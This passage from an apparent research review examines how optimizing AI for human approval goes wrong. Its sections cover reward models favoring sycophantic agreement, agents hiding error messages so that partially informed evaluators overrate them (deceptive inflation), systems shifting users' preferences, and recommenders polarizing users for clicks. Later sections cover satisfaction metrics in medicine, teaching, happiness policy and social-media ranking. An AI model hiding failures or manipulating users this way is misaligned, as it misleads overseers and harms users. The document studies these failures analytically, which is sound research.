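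This bias can arise even if raters favor neither side of any debate. If they reward conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal users, a dataset perfectly balanced between the two would still train the reward model to favor agreement.

### Measured reward gaps

To test whether real reward models have such gaps, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a language model to support the user's stance, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers using public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

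Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%. The share was similar for the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. Optimizing for these scores would wrongly favor agreement over correction on a large minority of questions.

The researchers then tested whether these gaps predict behavior by having a separate model answer the prompts and applying best-of-N selection to its answers. More selection produced more sycophancy on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less on the others. Some of this is close to guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The more informative finding is that gaps measured on scripted answers also predicted the results for answers that another model wrote without a script. The researchers also found more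 sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before, but they compared only one pair of models, and the training could have changed the model in other ways.

The 30 to 40% figure is best treated as rough for two reasons. The agreeing answers and the corrections came from different instructions, so they may also differ in warmth, length or confidence. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then seem to reward agreement. The researchers acknowledge this but didn't control for it. The prompts also vary in quality. One that they drew at random asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and it is hard to see what correcting the user would mean there.

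### The smallest correction that stops the increase

If agreement goes up because it earns too much reward, a developer can take some of the reward away. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that does this. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the original model, they find the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that it is unique, and that a developer could reach it by running the usual training with a penalty on answers that agree with a false claim:

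λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the muscle example, m₁ is 2.72 times m₀, so λ is exactly 0.5. Subtracting it cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the rate at 40%. If corrections have the larger average, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as before.

The correction only stops agreement from increasing. A model that initially agreed with false claims 40% of the time will still do so. The developer must also know during training which claims are false and which answers endorse them. Both are easy to determine for trivia but hard when a user implies a claim through tone or a selective account. A policy that optimizes against an automated detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take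 a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all false-claim prompts, which limits agreement on average but not on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues proved these results without training a model to test them.

### Uninformed evaluators

Better raters would solve the problem of bias, but not necessarily the problem studied in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The evaluator in this model has good values and draws sensible conclusions from the evidence, but doesn't see everything that happened. This is increasingly normal for people who rate AI agents, because an agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages before the user sees a result.

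In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then chooses whether and how to install CUDA, a software package for running computations on a graphics card. It can try the ordinary installation, add a command that hides any error messages, or skip CUDA. The evaluator sees only a log. Suppose that installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 10 to the evaluator, a broken one −5 and a skipped one 0, and hiding errors subtracts 1 because it makes later problems harder to diagnose. The ordinary attempt is then worth 2.5 on average, and the attempt with hidden errors 1.5.

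The evaluator's scores, however, favor hiding errors. A success looks the same whether or not the assistant hides errors, so she gives it 10. An ordinary failure leaves an error message, and she gives it −5. But after a hidden failure, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and she can't tell whether the assistant broke something or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she scores this log at 0.1 × −6, or −0.6. Hiding errors therefore earns an average score of 4.7, compared with 2.5 for honesty, so training on her scores will teach the assistant to hide errors.

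With these numbers, she would have to think a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time for honesty to score higher. When Lang and colleagues trained a policy in a small simulation of their version of this case, it switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

This behavior is called deceptive inflation. The trained policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the truly best policy does, and it gets a higher apparent score. Like manipulation, deceptive inflation doesn't require intent.

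An assistant may also produce worse results to reassure a suspicious evaluator. In a second example, an assistant installs a Python package, and the ordinary log shows nothing when installation succeeds. An evaluator who takes the empty log as a sign that the assistant skipped the job will underrate good work. The assistant can reassure her by printing a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy reduces underestimation but makes the real result worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

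The main theorem is that if optimizing such an evaluator's approval leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, it also leads to at least one of these two behaviors. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, this difference must be larger for that policy than for the best one. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

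The theorem describes the form that failure takes when it occurs, but doesn't establish that the policy with the highest apparent score is a bad one. That policy is also the one that truly performs best if the evaluator observes everything. The same holds if she knows exactly which policy she is judging and reasons perfectly about it, because she would then expect hidden errors and mark down silent logs accordingly. The theorem assumes that each course of events always produces the same log and that training has unlimited comparisons. Real evaluators are less rational than the one in the theorem, so Lang and colleagues think actual failures could be at least as bad.

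### Accounting for what the evaluator missed

An obvious response is to give the training algorithm a model of what the evaluator could see. If she scored a silent log while unsure what had happened, the algorithm can try to infer how she would have rated each possibility. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers her values completely and sometimes can't. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant hid errors, so her ratings show how she values the mixture of the two cases but not how she values either one alone. A learning system could infer that she places a very high value on installations with hidden errors, and no number of further comparisons would contradict it.

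The researchers tested the idea on simulated evaluators in four settings. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of them, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, since the ratings in that case were not enough to determine the best policy. They also prove that small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors about her values, provided that perfect knowledge of her beliefs would have been enough to identify those values. In practice, nobody has a precise model of what a person believes after skimming a log. It may be easier to show some evaluators everything, at greater expense, or to let them ask the system what it did, although asking helps only if the system answers truthfully.

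### Evaluators whom the system changes

Full information wouldn't help if the system can alter the person who judges it. Hibbard faced this problem when he tried to make machines relearn human values without corrupting them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model it formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decision-making. An ordinary Markov decision process contains the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states that a person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods, and preferences.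 Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world. The same action can therefore get different scores, depending on which θ the person is in when evaluating it.

In their simplest example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

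Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, which fits the paper's account of when influence becomes worthwhile. A system that looks one step ahead compares −100 with 0 and leaves Bob alone. Over two steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100, so the options tie. Over three steps it scores +100, and over ten steps +800. A system that looks three or more steps ahead and maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him. It doesn't need to deceive him in a way that a later survey could detect, because by then he sincerely approves.

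In the general pattern, the system loses reward once and then gains repeatedly. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and influence that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average score after the influence is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy will influence the person once the planning horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up reward) is long enough. Bob's case is slightly different, since he recovers when the pushing stops, but there too a single loss is followed by a repeated gain.

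Someone who thinks happiness or satisfaction is what matters could reply that the system has benefited Bob, since he loses 100 once and gains 100 every day after that. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument adds up scores from two versions of Bob as though they were on one scale, and philosophers dispute whether that can be done. Perhaps natural Bob should have objected more strongly, knowing how long he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But if he may raise his objection to −10,000 to block the change, converted Bob may raise his approval to match, and there is no obvious limit to how far each could go. A convinced hedonist could still insist that the scores measure pleasure and that pleasures do add up.

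### What short horizons cost

Because the gains from influence come later, training a system to ignore the future removes some of the danger. A system trained to look only one step ahead can't learn a five-step plan and has no incentive to accept a loss now for a gain later. Some developers train systems this way.

A short horizon removes much of what makes a system useful. Teaching someone a difficult concept, for example, takes many steps, and the first few may be frustrating. A short horizon also doesn't prevent harmful influence that works immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better reaction now but leaves the user disillusioned and harder to please. A system with a one-step horizon serves clickbait whenever the user is still trusting, because its objective excludes the later damage. With a longer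 horizon, the damage lowers the reward, so the system learns to avoid clickbait except perhaps at the last step, when no future reward is at stake. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No horizon is safe in general, because a short one ignores delayed harm and a long one makes patient manipulation worthwhile.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

If changing the horizon isn't enough, perhaps the objective should specify whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight proposals, using the cases of Bob and the clickbait recommender along with several other small ones. In one case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the greatest ambition of becoming a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does.

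| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts Bob over three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Converts Bob even over one step, because only converted Bob gets a say |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Pushes Derek into a life he hates; if Bob starts out converted, keeps him that way |
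| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Rules out good influence and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for this step only | Serves clickbait and pushes Derek into poetry |
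| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the designer's choice, and picking ambitious Derek still makes later Derek miserable |
| ParetoUD | Every version; the system may act only if none of them prefers inaction | Does nothing when the versions disagree too much |

These failures arise because a person's preferences can change and the system can influence how. Optimizing for the preferences a person has at one fixed time can sacrifice what they want at other times. Updating the objective as their preferences change gives the system a reason to steer those changes. Forbidding all influence would also forbid what a good tutor or therapist does, and requiring the person's agreement at every time would let an objection at any one time block an action.

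Inaction seems to be the right result for Bob, but this is much less clear in another case from Carroll and colleagues. Diana has a digital personal trainer. When she is tired, she doesn't want it to nudge her to exercise, and when she is energized, she is glad that it does. Her case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases the same way.

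This is the strongest argument in the paper, but it depends on the model leaving out what distinguishes the cases. A more detailed model might record that Diana set the goal herself, or that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues expect that nobody could specify every such detail for a system that talks to people about everything. That practical judgment is plausible but unproven. Their comparison also covers only eight objectives, so it doesn't prove that every other objective would fail.

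The analysis assumes that the system knows the reward function of every version of the person and how its actions change θ, which a real developer would not know. Some of the objectives also require knowing how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing, which is hard even to define for a recommender that someone has used since childhood. These assumptions make the negative result stronger, because the objectives have problems even when nothing has to be estimated.

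### A simulated recommender

Carroll and colleagues calculated the best policies for their examples by hand. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used simulated users to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would learn on its own to influence users. They say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it learns to make different recommendations than it would have if recommendations couldn't change what users want. The opportunity exists whenever recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, but a particular algorithm may not learn to exploit it.

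Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. There were five types of user. Those on the strong left, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on any others. Users could change in one way, based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own views. Each article from the other side made them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender was given no information that users could change. It used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation.

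The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to find out what kind of user it had. If the user leaned left, it spent the second quarter mostly showing right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. For the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which the user did click. It did the reverse with users on the right. Centrists had no opposing side to react against, so it showed them what they liked. The strategy also worked on kinds of user that hadn't appeared in training.

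The recommender loses some clicks early to gain more later, as it does when it converts Bob. Showing seven right-wing articles to the user on the strong left loses about two clicks. If that raises the chance of a click from 40% to the limit of 75%, the last 15 recommendations gain about five clicks.

Yet Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude rule with no deliberate tampering earned rewards similar to the learned policy's. The rule recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The algorithm still learned the tampering strategy each time they retrained it. The comparison is imperfect because random recommendations include some opposing articles and so polarize users a little by accident. But it suggests that a recommender could give up deliberate polarization without losing many clicks, and that ordinary training won't find that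 alternative unless something in the objective favors it.

One possible fix, similar to Hibbard's, is to reward the recommender for the clicks it would get from a fixed model of the user's original tastes. But if the user became interested in politics on their own, the recommender would keep choosing content to suit their original tastes. Scoring Bob by his initial preferences has the same problem.

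The simulation depends heavily on the rule that opposing articles polarize people. If these articles made users more moderate, or had no effect, the strategy would gain nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy with enough training. Commercial recommenders use neural networks on vastly larger problems and might never learn such a strategy, or might learn one that nobody thought to look for. Real users also read other things and talk to their friends, so a recommender would be only one of many influences on them.

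## Satisfaction scores and happiness surveys used as targets

Hospitals, universities and governments have collected ratings from real people for decades, and some tie money or careers to the results. These ratings show how people actually give approval, which a mathematical model has to assume. Researchers can also compare them with later outcomes, such as whether patients survived and whether students coped with the next course.

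### Patients

American health plans use patient satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, offers hospitals more money for higher scores. The worry is that patients often ask for tests and drugs that do them little good, and like doctors who agree to order them. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain.

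"The Cost of Satisfaction" used national survey data on 51,946 adults. They reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated their care from 0 to 10. The study tracked their health care use in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, deaths over an average of 3.9 years. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher health spending and 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, but were slightly less likely to visit the emergency room. Their risk of dying at any given time was 26% higher (hazard ratio 1.26) after adjustment for age, income, insurance and health. Since 3.8% of the whole group died, this is roughly one extra death per hundred patients.

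Serious illness might explain the link between satisfaction and mortality, since seriously ill people may rely more on their doctors, feel grateful to them, and die sooner for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. But when Fenton and colleagues excluded people who had poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the survey's list of eight chronic diseases left out cancer, for example.

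Two other details make it harder to attribute the excess deaths to overtreatment. The middle two groups had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither clearly different from 1, so the risk didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. Brenda Sirovich, in a commentary quoted in the forum thread *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was troubled that the excess in deaths was so much larger than the excess in hospital admissions. It is hard to see how a small amount of extra care could cause that many deaths.

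Later data support the finding on spending. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used data on 10,157 adults from the 2010–2011 rounds of the same survey and found that higher spending and better health were both associated with higher satisfaction.

Studies of hospital care look more favorable. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes work by Tsai and colleagues on major surgery. They found that Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction, partly because fewer patients were readmitted. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites a study by Boulding and colleagues that also linked satisfaction with inpatient care to fewer readmissions.

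These results are compatible with Fenton's, because Tsai compared hospitals and Fenton compared individual patients. A well-run ward may both explain things clearly and make fewer mistakes, while one patient may be happier than another because she got the antibiotics she asked for. Satisfaction could therefore be a decent guide to choosing a hospital but a poor basis for rewarding doctors' decisions, such as whether to order a scan.

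### Students

Patients choose their doctors, so satisfied and dissatisfied patients may differ in ways that no survey records. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in core courses. All calculus professors used the same syllabus and exams and shared the grading, with one professor marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2. The students then had to take further courses that built on calculus, such as aeronautics.

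At an ordinary university, strong students might choose a demanding professor and do well later whoever had taught them. Students who had a bad first course might also drop the subject and disappear from the data. Neither could happen in this study. Carrell and West also tested whether the assignment was random with respect to ability. They ran two sets of 80 tests, and one result in one set and three in the other were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about four in each set.

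Professors whose students did well on the calculus exam tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.36), but those whose students did well in the later courses tended to get lower ratings (−0.31). The pattern held for all six rating questions the paper reports, including one about how much students had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings.

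The effect on any one student was small, since a professor one standard deviation better than average raised later scores by about 5% of a standard deviation. The reason for the pattern is also uncertain. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it while others spent time on ideas that helped in later courses. But students who got a poor calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards, in which case the unpopular professors deserve less credit.

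Exam scores in the same course failed in much the same way as ratings, so replacing the ratings with this more objective measure would not have helped. A student finishing calculus doesn't yet know how she will do in aeronautics. Like the evaluator who sees only an installation log, she is missing evidence, but hers doesn't exist yet.

The evidence for a negative relationship between ratings and later results comes from one military academy, which admitted only 14% of its applicants in 2007, so the relationship may not hold at other universities.

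### Governments

Bhutan announced in the 1970s that it wanted to maximize gross national happiness instead of national income. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) accepts that surveys measure happiness fairly well but opposes making their results a target for governments to maximize. Politicians may want people to be happy, but they also want the benefits of office and the success of their party's ideas. Once their reputation depends on a happiness index, they have a reason to raise the number by whatever means is easiest, as Goodhart's law would predict.

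Governments have manipulated other indicators. Some have lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. When countries had to keep their deficits within 3% of national income to join Europe's monetary union, several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks. With happiness, a government could also choose among life satisfaction, daily mood and time spent in unpleasant states, and publicize whichever looked best.

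Citizens could misreport too. Someone who wants a new hospital in town might claim to be miserable. This danger seems smaller, because one person in a survey of 10,000 who answers 2 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.0005 points. *Happiness and public policies fundamental issues* (2022) also treats manipulation by governments as the more important problem. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) points to competition between parties as a safeguard.

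This argument is by analogy, because the precedents concern unemployment and deficits. Frey and Stutzer also raise an objection that would apply even if officials were honest. People adapt to many misfortunes, some faster than others. A government that simply added up happiness would therefore have a reason to let courts award less for the same injury to a victim who will soon feel fine. It would also have a reason to tax materialists less, because losing money upsets them more. Happiness surveys cannot settle whether it should do either.

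Frey and Stutzer would still publish happiness figures, including local ones, so that voters could compare governments. Officials would still have some incentive to manipulate the figures, but voters and rival parties could argue about what they meant.

### When the scale moves

Even honest survey answers can mislead if people change what they mean by a number. Suppose a woman's satisfaction rises from 7 to 8 to 9 on a fixed scale over three years. By the third year she has seen how much better life can get, so she raises the top of her own scale. Her answers over the three years are 7, 8 and 8, so the survey records only half of the improvement.

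Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, illustrates this with a lottery that gives some Tongans visas to live in New Zealand. The winners' incomes rose. When later asked to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest, they placed themselves no higher than applicants who had lost. Yet they put themselves 0.75 steps above where they had been in Tonga. The ladder concerns wealth rather than satisfaction, but researchers can check incomes, which makes a shift in how people use the scale easier to detect.

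When people say their lives have improved but their satisfaction scores stay flat, some wellbeing researchers blame faulty memory. In a German survey, how satisfied people remembered being a year earlier correlated at only 0.5 with the answers they had actually given. Fabian ran two new surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, designed to make memory errors an unconvincing explanation. The results suggest that people can think their lives are improving and still give the same number each year.

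Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for rescaling, or changes in how people use the happiness scale, by combining people's current ratings with their ratings of the past. In the corrected scores, Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, when incomes grew and raw happiness scores barely moved. They also use rescaling to explain why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war. The correction depends on how accurately people remember their past wellbeing, which is disputed. If the correction is roughly right, a government guided by raw scores would have missed a large gain in America and a large loss in Ukraine.

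Rescaling differs from the lowered expectations of the fox and the widows because someone who rescales feels the same and reports a different number, while someone who learns to want less may feel more satisfied. A system rewarded for higher reported satisfaction could exploit either effect.

### Which group is happier?

A happiness survey fixes the order of its answers but not the distances between them, so comparing averages can give different results depending on the numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another half the people are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If "very happy" counts as 2, "pretty happy" as 1 and "not too happy" as 0, both towns average 1. If "very happy" counts as 3 instead, the second town's average rises to 1.5, and if it counts as 1.5, the average falls to 0.75.

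Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, show that the ranking can flip even when one group's answers look better on any choice of values:

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group B can have the higher average happiness even though group A seems happier, because happiness is presumably continuous and each answer covers a range of it. Bond and Lang assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that everyone switches from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" at 0 and from "pretty happy" to "very happy" at 1. The curve that fits group A then has an average of −0.18, and the one for group B has an average of −0.14. Fewer people in group A gave the middle answer, which implies a wider curve. Because more than half of the group is below 0, widening the curve lowers the average.

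Even if researchers choose the bell curve, stretching one end of the scale can reverse the averages again without changing anyone's rank. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected this every time the data allowed a test.

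### Replies from wellbeing researchers

One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. Stretching a scale never changes who is in the middle, so Bond and Lang's reversals disappear if researchers read the same estimates as medians, as *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out. The median works well for describing a population, but it would be a bad target because a policy could make the unhappiest 40% of people much more miserable without moving it.

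Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, instead asked how unevenly people would have to space the numbers on the scale to overturn published findings. Their experiments suggest that most people space them fairly evenly. They then reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals. About 60% of the results can change sign if any degree of unevenness is allowed, and about 25% can if only the mild unevenness that their experiments make plausible is allowed.

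The sizes of effects were less robust than their signs. Researchers can be fairly confident that unemployment lowers satisfaction, but the estimated income needed to make up for it varies substantially with small changes to the scale. This is a bigger problem for an optimizer than for a researcher, because maximizing satisfaction requires deciding how much of one good to trade for another.

There is also evidence that satisfaction scores predict what people do next. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave low scores to their home, relationship, job or health were more likely to move, separate, quit or go to hospital the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of variables such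 as income, education and marital status, though often by a small margin. The relationships were close to linear. People who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

This makes it very hard to dismiss satisfaction scores as noise. It doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang, who note that exam scores also predict later success without measuring achievement in equal steps. Nor does it address Frey and Stutzer's worry, because nobody was trying to raise the scores in these surveys. The results therefore don't show whether a 6 would still predict staying in a job if managers earned bonuses for collecting 6s. In a Purdue University article by Paul (2019), Bond advised using several measures, although "people like a single summary score".

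### From doctors and professors to machines

Ratings of AI assistants have the same timing problem as ratings of medical visits and courses. Patients rate a visit before they know how the treatment will turn out, and students rate a course before they need what it taught. Similarly, a user who gives an assistant a thumbs-up usually does so before knowing how well its answer will work out.

The human cases are a weaker guide to a model's motives. A doctor who wants good scores usually also wants patients to live, and Fenton and colleagues note that doctors must sometimes raise unwelcome subjects such as drug use or the risks of a test the patient wants. Some professors at the academy evidently taught in ways that helped students later despite lower ratings. A model trained only on approval would have no such commitment unless it had acquired one earlier in training. Developers can choose to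 supply one by also rewarding accuracy or safety.

Doctors and professors can also do only so much to win approval. A doctor has a few minutes with a patient and can write prescriptions, and a professor gives the same lecture to about 20 students. An AI assistant can adjust every reply to the person reading it, and training can try huge numbers of replies and reinforce whatever scores well. For both reasons, chasing satisfaction in hospitals and classrooms could do less harm than strong optimization would.

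Some differences favor machines, though. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which patients stayed satisfied without getting what they had asked for, provided the doctor took their concerns seriously. Doctors struggle to do this because it requires longer visits, but an AI assistant can talk with one user at length without keeping others waiting. Developers can also randomly assign users to different versions of a model, whereas Carrell and West had to rely on a military academy that randomly assigned students to professors. Developers would still have to follow those users long enough to measure later outcomes, as Carrell and West did with students' grades in later courses such as aeronautics.

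## Field studies of recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show each person. Social media companies train theirs mostly on what users click, watch and reply to, so billions of people already use software optimized for a form of approval. Researchers can pay people to switch to a different feed or stop using one, and compare them with people who kept their usual feed.

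### From clicks to a ranking score

When someone opens a feed, the platform predicts how likely that person is to react to each available post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(emoji reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

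A recommender's rankings depend heavily on the weight it gives each type of engagement. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz quotes company documents that list the points Facebook assigned in early 2018: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo's expected score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political insult might have a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry emoji and a 3% chance of a substantial comment, for a score of 1.15. The insult would rank above the photo, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it.

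Platforms treat this score as a measure of what people want because they assume that people's choices show what they value, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Clicks are plentiful, whereas few users answer surveys. Ranking also keeps people on the site. In a 2018 presentation published in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns it off.

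### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement can mislead a platform even if the people running it care only about making users happy. They give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item it wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side may still carry the user on to the next one, with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The expected results of a visit are:

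net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

If v is 2 and W is 1, different kinds of content produce these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the user's real interest longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.909 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

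Both changes can double the session from 10 items to 20, but one doubles the benefit and the other eliminates it. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish them. If the platform makes the content any more moreish than in the last row, the expected benefit turns negative and the user stops visiting, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since something gripping may also be worth watching. If v rises from 2 to 2.2 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, the benefit rises from 10 to 11. So whether engagement tracks benefit depends on the content the platform can offer.

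The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. A hedonist could object that the impulsive side's enjoyment should count too. The model also assumes that users can estimate the benefit of a visit and will stay away if it is negative, so in the model nobody regularly uses a platform that leaves them worse off.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking showed users the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

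The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary), and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27, but also slightly happier, by 0.12. The researchers had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep whatever brings people back.

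Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own experiments, the engagement ranking had increased time on the site, so engagement and stated preference seem to conflict for political tweets but roughly agree overall.

The audit covered one moment for each person, so it can't show how the algorithm affects people over months. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

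### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook gave wellbeing as the reason for a major change to its ranking. Its *Hard Questions* (2017) said that health and happiness depend heavily on strong relationships, and that the company wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions with friends. A month later, Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that posts likely to start conversations would move up the feed.

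The internal documents, which former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed to Congress and regulators, give a second motive. Much of what the public knows about them comes from reporters' quotations. According to Metz, people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and staff developed the new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that added likes or comments to posts to predict how much more people would write. The points therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what made them post, but neither the survey nor the experiments measured whether anyone became happier.

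The company also multiplied the points by 0.5 if two people's only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a 30-point comment from a stranger counted for 9.

The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. According to an internal note from November 2019, it increased interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed during 2018. But it reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

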